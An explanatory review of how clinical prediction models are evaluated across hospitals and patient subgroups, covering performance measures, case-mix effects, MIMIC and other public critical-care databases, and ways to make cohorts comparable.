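# How clinical prediction models and their subgroup gaps vary between hospitals and regions, and what MIMIC and other public critical-care data can show

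## What clinical prediction models do and how their performance is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's recorded data into a risk of a defined outcome, such as death in hospital or the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Some models are short equations. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested one that predicts intensive-care mortality across US hospitals in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. It uses 14 items from the first 24 hours of a stay: twelve vital signs and laboratory results, the patient's age, and whether the admission was for planned surgery. Other models update their predictions throughout the day, such as the Epic Sepsis Model from the medical-records company Epic Systems, which gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the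 score passes a level chosen by the health system, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Mortality scores are also used to compare quality of care between units or to adjust costs for how ill the patients were.

After a model passes its test at one hospital, judging how well it works for groups with few patients there can be as hard as judging how well it will work at another hospital. *P-WIN deployment*, a report on a model that predicts critical deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit, gives a sensitivity (the share of deterioration events that the model caught) of 83% in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), and the report describes the model as fair. But the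 95% confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the true gap could be almost zero or very large.

### The measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous before surgery. All the measures are calculated on one dataset of 894 women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. The same calculations apply to models used in intensive care.

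| Measure | Definition | ADNEX example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.91: the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration intercept | Whether predicted risks are too low (above 0) or too high (below 0) on average | 0.81: too low |
| Calibration slope | Whether predicted risks are too extreme (below 1) or too timid (above 1) | 0.93: about right |
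| Threshold | The predicted risk at or above which someone acts | 10%: the model flags 578 women |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| False negative rate | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag; 1 minus sensitivity | 20 of 434, or 5% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
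| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 414 of 578, or 72% |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for major surgery. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no particular AUROC makes a model useful.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, needs its own check. The analyst fits a small regression to the validation data:

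log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b. The calibration intercept is a, estimated with b fixed at 1. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.25, so a woman given a 10% risk by ADNEX had a risk nearer 20%. Neither the slope nor the intercept is enough alone. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) applied a model of death after a heart attack to 38,642 patients. The total number of deaths matched the prediction almost exactly and the AUROC was 0.81, yet the slope was 0.72. Predictions were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%. These errors would not affect a doctor deciding at a risk of 5% or 10%, which is why Riley and colleagues want a calibration plot over the whole range as well as the summary numbers.

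Choosing a threshold means judging how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a missed case. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, so two hospitals can reasonably use the same model at different thresholds. Net benefit is a performance measure that includes this judgement. It equals the share of all patients who are true positives, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives, where t is the threshold. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman the major operation. The gain is real but much smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

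Opinions differ on how much weight threshold-based measures deserve. Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models because imposing a cut-off discards information about the predicted risk. That objection is reasonable when a doctor reads the risk as a number. But a sepsis alert either fires or doesn't, and the false negative rate measures how often it fails to fire for patients who have sepsis.

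### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on the same population it was developed on, for instance by holding back some patients or by resampling. Its main use is to detect overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its sample. To show how large this effect can be, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly drew samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, built a mortality model on each sample and tested it on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 with small samples.

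External validation tests a finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. MIMIC is a public database drawn from one Boston hospital, so testing a model on a random hold-out from the data used to build it is internal validation, even if the hold-out contains thousands of patients. Testing on the same hospital's later patients counts as external validation, but it gives little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals.

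A single external validation is also not enough to establish how well a model performs. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tests one model in many separate cohorts of patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. Its AUROC averaged 0.74, but it was 0.84 in one cohort and 0.52, barely better than chance, in another. A team that tested the model in only one of those two cohorts would have judged it too favourably or too harshly. Some models perform more consistently. Collins and colleagues cite a model of deterioration in COVID-19 whose AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 when its developers held out each of nine UK regions in turn. A single validation cannot show how much a model's performance varies, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call it "only a snapshot" in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction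 model*.

### How case mix changes the results

Case mix is the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, diagnosis, severity and other traits that affect risk. Some performance measures change automatically with case mix, and positive predictive value is the clearest example.

A sepsis model with the same sensitivity and specificity at two hospitals has a lower positive predictive value at the one where sepsis is less common. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.90, and that 7.1% of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 2.2% at the other. These are the highest and lowest rates among the four US health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Among 10,000 patients at the high-rate hospital, the model flags 426 of the 710 with sepsis and 929 of the 9,290 without, so its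 positive predictive value is 426 out of 1,355, or about 31%. Among 10,000 patients at the low-rate hospital, it flags 132 of the 220 with sepsis and 978 of the 9,780 without, so its positive predictive value is about 12%. Staff get roughly two false alarms for each true one at the high-rate hospital and more than seven at the low-rate hospital.

Assuming equal specificity isolates the effect of the sepsis rate, but in practice specificity also varies. With sensitivity set at 0.60 in each place, Wong and colleagues measured a specificity of 0.88 at the system with the highest sepsis rate and 0.96 at the one with the lowest. This narrowed the gap in positive predictive value to 26% and 20%, respectively.

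AUROC does not depend on the outcome rate in this direct way, but it does depend on the mix of patients as well as on the model. For example, suppose a model is exactly right about two kinds of patient, one with a 5% risk of dying and the other with a 45% risk. A general hospital admits 500 of each, and 25 low-risk and 225 high-risk patients die. If each patient who died is paired with each who survived, the patient who died has the higher score in 57% of pairs, and the scores are equal in 39%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.77. A referral centre admits 100 low-risk and 900 high-risk patients. Most pairs there consist of two high-risk patients with the same score, so the AUROC drops to 0.57 even though every predicted risk is still correct.

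Real hospitals differ less, but the effect is still large enough to matter. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the apparent decline came from testing the models on people who were more alike. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar patients, so the proportion may differ in ordinary hospital records.

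Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that whether a model's AUROC or its calibration changes in a new setting depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or result from it. In prognosis, traits such as age influence survival. If patients at a new hospital have a different mix of traits, but those traits affect survival in the same way, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings used to predict it, so if only the frequency of disease differs, AUROC stays the same and calibration changes.

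The evidence for this theory is suggestive. In 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times larger for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration, so half of the theory went untested. Sepsis alerts also fit the theory poorly, because age and chronic illness precede the infection, while fever and low blood pressure may already be its effects. The theory is most useful for mortality models, where a lower AUROC with steady calibration may just mean that the patients are different, but a marked change in calibration is a reason to investigate.

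### Subgroup gaps

A subgroup gap is the difference in a stated performance measure between two patient groups. Stating the measure matters because the gap's size, and even its direction, can depend on it. Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic Sepsis Model silently at three hospitals around Boston and compared age groups at one alert threshold, a score of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | False negative rate | Specificity |
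|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 of 7,647 | 0.87 | 64.8% | 99.2% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 of 16,485 | 0.86 | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| Over 69 | 550 of 7,808 | 0.75 | 32.9% | 67.8% |

Patients under 34 and patients aged 34 to 69 have nearly the same AUROC, but the alert missed 65% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 41% in the middle group. The younger group's sensitivity of 35% is uncertain because it is based on only 54 cases (a rough 95% interval is 24% to 49%), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Patients over 69 have by far the lowest AUROC, yet the alert missed the smallest share of sepsis cases in this group. It also fired for almost a third of the patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis. Reporting only AUROC would have raised concern about the oldest patients and hidden the high share of missed cases among the youngest.

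All these figures use one score per hospital stay. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction separately, the model's overall AUROC was 0.62 instead of 0.86. Comparisons between groups or hospitals therefore also need to use the same unit, whether that is the stay or the individual prediction.

Equal AUROCs can hide such a gap because AUROC summarises the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) points out that equal AUROCs for two groups guarantee only that their continuous ROC curves cross at some point, which is not known in advance. Even if the curves were identical, the groups could have different error rates, because the same threshold can fall at a different point on each curve. This seems to happen in the age data, where young patients have lower scores, so a cut-off of 25 flags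 few of them, with or without sepsis.

A model whose predicted risks are perfectly correct can still have different false negative rates in two patient groups, so a gap alone does not show that the model is faulty. Suppose the general hospital and the referral centre from the earlier example are two such groups. A threshold of 10% misses 25 of 250 deaths in the lower-risk group (10%) and 5 of 410 in the higher-risk group (1.2%). Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually have unequal sensitivity when groups differ in their distribution of risk. The model still misses these patients, but retraining cannot remove a gap that a perfect model would also have, so a different remedy is needed.

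Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model can also mislead by looking accurate for every group when the recorded data misrepresent the patients. Sepsis is a likely example, because the definition Wong and colleagues used counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the false negative rate leaves out those cases, and the gap between groups looks smaller than it is.

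The number of events also matters, because a false negative rate is calculated only from patients who had the outcome, and a small group may have only a handful of them. One hospital in the study by Singh and colleagues had 74 patients in its combined African American, Hispanic and Asian group, and its gaps were very different from those at the other hospitals. At the death rates typical of the hospitals in that study, 3.9% to 9.3%, a group of 74 would include between three and seven deaths. One more missed death would raise the group's false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

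## Choosing the data: MIMIC and the other public intensive-care and emergency databases

Measuring how a model's performance varies between hospitals requires records from many hospitals, but most public intensive-care databases cover only one. The best known, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), covers only patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology compiles MIMIC and distributes it through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data.

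### MIMIC from 2001 to 2022

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* reports that the first MIMIC combined bedside monitor recordings with details transcribed from the paper records of over 90 patients. MIMIC-II took its clinical information from the hospital's digital systems, and MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covered more than 40,000 patients. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* counts 38,597 of these as adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Researchers can still download MIMIC-III, and Johnson, Pollard and Mark published its current version, 1.4, as *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016).

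In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive-care recording system, Philips CareVue, with MetaVision. MIMIC-III contains records from both systems, while MIMIC-IV begins in 2008 and takes its intensive-care charting only from MetaVision. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine databases to study how models transfer between hospitals. It took only the 34,154 CareVue stays from MIMIC-III and treated them as a separate database, which also avoided double-counting patients who appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

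The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology announced the first release of MIMIC-IV in *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020). Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues describe the current release, version 3.1 from October 2024, in *MIMIC-IV* (2024). It covers 364,627 people seen between 2008 and 2022, but only the 65,366 who had an intensive-care stay are available for an intensive-care study. Some of them returned to intensive care, so they account for 94,458 stays. About 141,000 of the others only visited the emergency department.

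The database has two main parts. One comes from the hospital-wide record and includes laboratory results, prescriptions, billing codes and demographic details such as race, primary language and insurance. The other comes from MetaVision, the bedside charting system, and includes vital signs, fluids and procedures. Johnson and colleagues deliberately did not clean the data, so analysts have to find impossible values themselves.

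Three datasets can be linked to MIMIC-IV: MIMIC-IV-ED has observations from the emergency department, MIMIC-IV-Note has free-text clinical notes, and MIMIC-CXR has chest X-rays. Linking them changes which patients are in the study. For example, the X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only patients who came through the emergency department, so a model that needs an X-ray is tested on a narrower group than the full database.

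Analysts should also record which release they used. Version 2.0 removed newborns and added out-of-hospital deaths from state records, which raised the number of intensive-care patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. Version 2.1 withdrew 15,748 patients, whom the laboratory keeps as a private test set. Version 3.0 changed the code numbers for some laboratory tests by mistake, and version 3.1 restored them. A script written for version 2.2 could therefore have picked up the wrong tests in 3.0, or none, without an error message.

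### What de-identification removes

To protect patients, the laboratory replaces record numbers with random ones and moves every date to between 2100 and 2200. All of a patient's dates move by the same number of days, so two blood tests taken four hours apart stay four hours apart. The shift differs between patients, so two patients with admission dates in 2130 may have come to the hospital in different years.

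An analyst can recover the approximate year of an admission. Each patient has one shifted "anchor year" and a label that places it in one of five consecutive three-year periods, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. For example, if a patient's anchor year is 2158 and the label is 2011–2013, an admission in 2158 took place between 2011 and 2013, and one in 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015.

This is enough to compare a model's performance in early and late periods. *TWICE* (2026), which tests a model that forecasts how intensive-care patients progress, limits its MIMIC-IV sample to stays from 2017 or later, which the labels allow. But the labels are too coarse to compare the six months before a new sepsis protocol with the six months after it, and the last period combines the first wave of COVID-19 with 2022. Researchers also cannot work out which patients were in the unit on the same day, so they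 cannot use MIMIC-IV to test whether a model does worse when the unit is full.

Ages are less of a problem. MIMIC-IV records everyone over 89 in their anchor year as 91. This doesn't affect a comparison of patients above and below 70, but a model that uses age as a predictor will treat a woman of 99 as 91. MIMIC-IV records deaths only up to one year after a patient's last discharge, which is long enough to study deaths in hospital or within 30 days.

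### Getting access, and what the agreement allows

MIMIC is free, but applicants must complete an online course on research with human data, apply to PhysioNet for credentials and sign a data use agreement. The course is "Data or Specimens Only Research", from the training provider CITI. In its instructions for a May 2026 hackathon, Georgia Tech tells students to register for the course as affiliates of MIT, whatever their own university. The application also requires the full training report, not just the certificate, and a referee who replies promptly.

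Teams should apply early, because PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned in June of significant delays in reviewing applications due to staffing changes. In October it warned of slow downloads as demand grew. In November PhysioNet released a command-line tool that downloads a named version of a dataset and checks each file against a published checksum, so teams can more easily confirm that they are working from identical files.

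Since 2025, access has also depended on a researcher's location and affiliations. PhysioNet blocks certain controlled-access datasets for users in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or with affiliations there, to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). The notice does not list the datasets, so an international team has to check each one. In December 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) proposed a common policy for controlled-access data that cites the same rule.

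The terms of use also limit what a multi-hospital evaluation can do:

- **Language models.** The agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties, including through a company's programming interface. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models locally. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it keeps no data, trains on none of it and allows no human review.
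- **Trained models.** PhysioNet's guidelines treat a model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and ask researchers who want to share one to do so through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. A team that plans to send a MIMIC-trained model to other hospitals for testing needs to settle this first.
- **Hospital identities.** Under the PhysioNet licence, users may not try to identify any institution in the data. This rules out matching a coded hospital to public information about its staffing or neighbourhood, even when that might explain why a model failed there.

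### Why so much research uses one hospital

MIMIC was available early, contains detailed records and costs nothing. It comes with a public code repository, so new users do not have to write every definition from scratch. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Foehringer Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, argues that when data are slow and expensive to get, researchers drop their riskiest ideas first. By 2022 MIMIC had more than 25,000 credentialed users in over 110 countries, according to HeroX, a prize-competition website.

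Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of what these users produced, in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*. They found 1,307 clinical papers, published up to August 2022, that used at least one of four databases: MIMIC, HiRID from Switzerland, AmsterdamUMCdb from the Netherlands, and eICU, which covers many US hospitals. MIMIC-III appeared in 905 papers (69%), MIMIC-IV in 197 and MIMIC-II in 107, while 196 used eICU, six used AmsterdamUMCdb and none used HiRID. About nine in ten papers used only one database. The studies typically covered 11 years of admissions, the span of MIMIC-III, which suggests that many teams used the whole database.

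Well over 80% of the papers would include patients from the Boston hospital even if no paper that used eICU or AmsterdamUMCdb also used MIMIC. This share applies only to research on open databases. Kallout and colleagues excluded papers that used an open database only for external validation, so eICU is used as a test set more often than its count suggests. The papers' authors were much more widely spread than the patients. The corresponding author was in China for 53% of the papers and in the United States for 28%.

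Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) had earlier found a similar concentration outside intensive care, in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*. They looked at models for clinical tasks, mostly ones that interpret medical images. Of 56 studies with US patients whose location they could identify, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. These figures are old and don't cover mortality or sepsis models, but there is no more recent count by state for intensive care.

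External validation has not fully corrected the problem. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that it was becoming more common but was still the exception, and relied heavily on the same few datasets. If most teams train on MIMIC and test on eICU, they are all testing whether models transfer from Boston to the same set of hospitals as they were in 2014 and 2015.

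### What one academic hospital cannot show

MIMIC's patients all come from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Adding more of them would make estimates of a model's performance there more precise, but wouldn't show how much performance varies between hospitals. The same applies to subgroup gaps. Researchers can use MIMIC to test whether a model misses more deaths among Black patients than among White patients at that hospital, but not whether the gap is larger elsewhere or whether Black patients nationally are more often treated at hospitals where the model works badly.

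Local habits are also hard to detect using data from one hospital. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so receiving one also predicts death. The strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital's doctors prescribe them. A model trained on MIMIC can learn the Boston prescribing pattern, and doing so will improve its score on a random hold-out from the same hospital.

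Beth Israel Deaconess is also a large teaching hospital that takes referrals. A small community hospital may send its sickest patients elsewhere, and a rural one may have fewer specialists and run some tests less often. MIMIC has no patients treated in those settings, so researchers can't use it to check whether a model still works there.

MIMIC remains good for developing methods, looking for changes over time and studying subgroup gaps within one hospital. A team can also use it to write and debug its whole evaluation before asking other hospitals to run it.

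### The alternatives at a glance

In *Sharing is caring*, Jagesar, Dam and colleagues (2025) searched for all public intensive-care datasets of adults and found seven. Only two, eICU and Northwestern ICU, cover more than one US hospital. The table also includes MIMIC-III, a Chinese paediatric database and a Brazilian one released in 2026. Sizes for Northwestern ICU, SICdb and the two Chinese databases are from Londschien and colleagues, and those for HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb are from *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*.

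| Database | Hospitals | Years | Size | Race recorded | Hospital identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1, Boston | 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults, plus newborns | Yes | One hospital |
| MIMIC-IV | 1, Boston | 2008–2022 | 94,458 stays | Yes | One hospital |
| eICU | 208, across the US | 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 stays | Yes | Yes, as a code |
| Northwestern ICU | 12, around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 stays | Confirm before planning | Confirm before planning |
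| HiRID | 1, Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,905 admissions | No | One hospital |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 1, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 23,106 admissions | No | One hospital |
| SICdb | 1, Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,115 stays | No | One hospital |
| Paediatric Intensive Care database | 1, Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 stays | Not in US categories | One hospital |
| Zigong | 1, Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 stays | Not in US categories | One hospital |
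| MIMIC-BR | 1 institution, Brazil | Three years between 2015 and 2025 | 30,599 patients | When available | One institution |

### Databases with many US hospitals

The eICU Collaborative Research Database comes from a Philips telehealth programme in which clinicians at a remote centre help monitor intensive-care patients. It covers 335 units at 208 hospitals, as Pollard, Johnson and colleagues report in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2019), but some papers mistakenly give 335 as the number of hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess does not take part in the programme, so testing a MIMIC model on eICU is an external validation.

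The most important field for comparing hospitals is `hospitalid`, which uniquely identifies each hospital, according to the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *Overview of the eICU data*. The eICU database also gives each hospital's region, teaching status and bed-number band. It doesn't record whether a hospital is rural, and the licence forbids identifying the hospitals. A team can therefore compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals, or the Midwest with the South, but can only guess at a model's performance in rural hospitals from bed numbers.

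Pollard and colleagues sampled patients from each hospital in proportion to its share of the programme's full archive, so large hospitals contribute more stays. The average is about 960 stays per hospital. At the death rates that Singh and colleagues found, an average-sized hospital would have roughly 37 to 89 deaths, and a small one would have fewer. These counts are enough to estimate how much performance varies across the whole set, but not to judge most hospitals individually.

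Many hospitals also lack some types of data, because Philips collected each type through a separate electronic connection and not every unit had them all. Units without a laboratory connection have no blood results in the database, even though staff took blood every day. *TWICE* included only hospitals that had charted heart rate for at least half of their stays and had named medication orders for at least half, which left 133 of the 208. The 75 excluded hospitals may differ from the rest in ways that affect model performance, so an evaluation should report how many hospitals it excluded and what kind they were.

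The hospitals in eICU are not a random sample of US hospitals either, because hospitals that buy remote monitoring may differ from those that don't. Its patients are also less ill than those in some other databases, with 21% receiving ventilatory support compared with 83% in AmsterdamUMCdb. Its greatest weakness is probably that its data end in 2015, so it cannot show how COVID-19, newer sepsis guidelines or later changes to electronic records have affected model performance.

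Northwestern ICU (NWICU) is much more recent. Its 12 hospitals are all in one region, so they probably vary less than hospitals across the country. Londschien and colleagues found its data sparser than those of most other databases and treated it, along with the two Chinese databases, as one of the hardest tests for a model trained elsewhere. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) still uses version 0.1.0, so later releases may change the database's contents. A team that wants to analyse the hospitals separately should first confirm that the files identify the hospital for each stay.

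*Collaborative Resource for Intensive care Translational science, Informatics, Comprehensive Analytics, and Learning* (Luo, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger resource, CRITICAL. It combines records from several US sites for about 400,000 critical-care patients, including their inpatient and outpatient care before and after intensive care. Researchers could therefore use it to study questions that a database limited to the hospital stay cannot answer, such as whether a model's errors depend on how much earlier medical history is available. They can get access through Northwestern University, under a separate agreement.

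### Databases outside the United States

Researchers can use the three European databases to test whether a model still works when the country, equipment and clinical practice change. HiRID is especially detailed, with measurements every two to five minutes, according to *SurvBench* (2025). AmsterdamUMCdb includes patients from a high-dependency unit as well as intensive care, and researchers must apply for it outside PhysioNet. None of the three has a race field, so they cannot show whether a racial gap found in the United States also appears in Europe.

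The data include only one hospital from each country. If a MIMIC model does badly in Bern, the reason may be something about Switzerland or about that hospital, and no analysis of HiRID alone can separate the two. It would therefore be wrong to report the result as the model's performance in Switzerland.

The two Chinese databases cover only particular kinds of patient. The Paediatric Intensive Care database comes from a children's hospital, so researchers should not expect a model built for adults to work on it. The Zigong database includes only patients with a suspected infection, so testing a sepsis model on it cannot measure how often the model raises false alarms among the many intensive-care patients without a suspected infection. Both databases have few measurements of mean arterial pressure, which many definitions of circulatory failure require.

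MIMIC-BR, released in May 2026, is from Einstein Hospital Israelita in Brazil. Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, present it as a way to improve the representation of Latin American patients. It does not yet look suitable for testing a mortality model, because deaths are almost certainly missing. All 30,599 patients had at least one intensive-care admission, but the table of deaths in hospital has only 46 entries, or 0.15% of patients. Users need approval from the contributors for each study and could ask about the missing deaths when they apply.

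### Emergency department data

Fewer public datasets cover emergency care than intensive care. The main alternative to MIMIC-IV-ED is MC-MED, which covers 118,385 adult visits to Stanford's emergency department between 2020 and 2022. *SurvBench* uses MC-MED to predict whether and when a patient goes home, enters the hospital, stays for observation or goes to intensive care.

A team can use MIMIC-IV-ED and MC-MED to train a model at one academic emergency department and test it at another on the opposite coast. This is a useful check, but two sites are too few to estimate how much performance varies between hospitals. Admission is also hard to compare across sites, because whether a patient with chest pain is admitted or kept for observation depends partly on free beds and hospital policy. A model trained on MIMIC-IV-ED can therefore look inaccurate at Stanford, where MC-MED was collected,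 only because Stanford makes that decision differently.

The Spanish hospital group HM Hospitales has also shared data on 4,479 patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, including their emergency care. Because the data cover only these patients, they can help test a COVID-19 model but not a general triage model.

### Sharing the analysis instead of the data

Hospitals that use the Common Longitudinal ICU data Format (CLIF) put their own records into the same format and run the same code on them, so they don't need a central database. A group of clinicians and data scientists began to develop CLIF in 2023 (Rojas, Lyons and colleagues, 2024, *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*).

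Each site first converts its records into a common set of 23 tables, for subjects such as vital signs, laboratory tests, breathing support and dialysis. The format keeps the local name of each item alongside a shared category. For example, a haemoglobin test that one hospital calls "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED" also has the category "Hemoglobin". The same code can use these categories at every site, and local staff can check the original name if a result looks wrong.

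To test a model, the coordinating team publishes the finished model and the scripts that select patients, remove impossible values and calculate performance. Each site runs them on its own computers and returns only the results, so no patient's record leaves the hospital. Rojas and colleagues tested a mortality model this way at eight health systems, and its performance varied among them.

Those eight systems include 33 hospitals and had 94,356 intensive-care admissions in 2020 and 2021. The share of Black patients ranged from 7% to 66%, so CLIF is well suited to testing whether a subgroup gap is the same everywhere. Data from a large site can be informative even at the smallest share. A system of average size with 7% Black patients would have about 830 admissions in that group and, at the overall death rate of 9.5%, nearly 80 deaths. An average eICU hospital with the same share would have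 about 67 such stays and perhaps three to six deaths.

The approach has drawbacks. Each of the eight sites needed its own ethics approval, and converting the records took substantial expertise in both data science and critical care, which a small hospital may not have. The coordinating team also cannot inspect another site's records when a result seems odd. If one hospital has mapped a blood test to the wrong category, the error can look like poor model performance until someone there investigates.

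CLIF's coverage is uneven too. All eight systems are linked to universities, and three are in or around Chicago. Rojas and colleagues reported the mortality model's performance for each health system, not for each of the 33 hospitals, so readers cannot compare a system's main teaching hospital with its smaller community hospitals. The format allows a finer breakdown, so a new study could ask every site to run the evaluation separately for each hospital.

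Northwestern is one of the eight systems, so its patients from 2020 and 2021 may appear in both CLIF and NWICU. A team that trains a model on NWICU and tests it through CLIF should leave Northwestern out of the test.

### Matching the question to the source

| Question | Suitable source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Has performance at one hospital changed over the years? | MIMIC-IV | Real dates known only to within about three years |
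| Does a model miss more deaths in one racial, language or insurance group at a given hospital? | MIMIC-IV | The answer applies only to Beth Israel Deaconess |
| How much does performance vary between US hospitals or regions? | eICU | Data from 2014–2015; many hospitals lack some variables |
| Do subgroup gaps differ between hospitals? | eICU, or CLIF for recent patients | Few events per group at many eICU hospitals; CLIF needs the sites' cooperation |
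| Does performance vary within one recent regional health system? | NWICU, if the files identify the hospital | One region and sparser data |
| Does a US model work under another country's clinical practice? | HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb, SICdb | One hospital per country and no race field |
| Does a model for children work at another hospital? | Paediatric Intensive Care database | One Chinese hospital; few blood pressure measurements |
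| Does an emergency model transfer between hospitals? | MIMIC-IV-ED and MC-MED | Two academic hospitals with different admission practices |
| Does a model work at rural hospitals? | Records from those hospitals, ideally in CLIF format | No public database identifies rural hospitals |

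## Making hospitals comparable: patients, outcomes, variables and demographic labels

Before running a model at several hospitals, an analyst has to decide which patients to include, what counts as the outcome, which local codes mean the same thing and how to group patients by race or ethnicity. Each decision can create or hide a difference in the model's performance between hospitals.

### Which patients to include

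Changing which patients are included can affect the results more than changing the hospital does. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated Epic sepsis model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. Their 198,494 adult visits include everyone who came to the emergency department, and 68% ended there without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Few of the people sent home had sepsis, and those without it were easy to tell apart from patients who had it. The same model would therefore appear much worse at a hospital that counted only admitted patients.

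Teams also need a rule for repeat stays. If one patient's stays fall in both the training and the test data, the team is partly testing the model on a patient it was trained on. Most teams avoid this by keeping only each patient's first stay. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that tracks how each exclusion changes a sample, and applies it to MIMIC-IV.

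| Step | Stays left | Deaths in intensive care | On Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 94,458 | 7,528 (8.0%) | 54.9% |
| First stay of each patient | 65,366 | 4,881 (7.5%) | 52.7% |
| At least 12 hours long, with a creatinine result | 61,360 | 4,138 (6.7%) | 52.9% |

Anyone with a second stay must have survived the first, so keeping only first stays leaves out deaths that occurred in later stays. The last step removed 6% of the patients but 15% of the deaths. Ellen and colleagues suggest treating a standardised difference above 0.1 between steps as a possible warning sign. The difference in mortality at the last step was only 0.03, so a team that relied on this threshold would not have noticed the loss. It is safer to report the number of deaths at every step as well.

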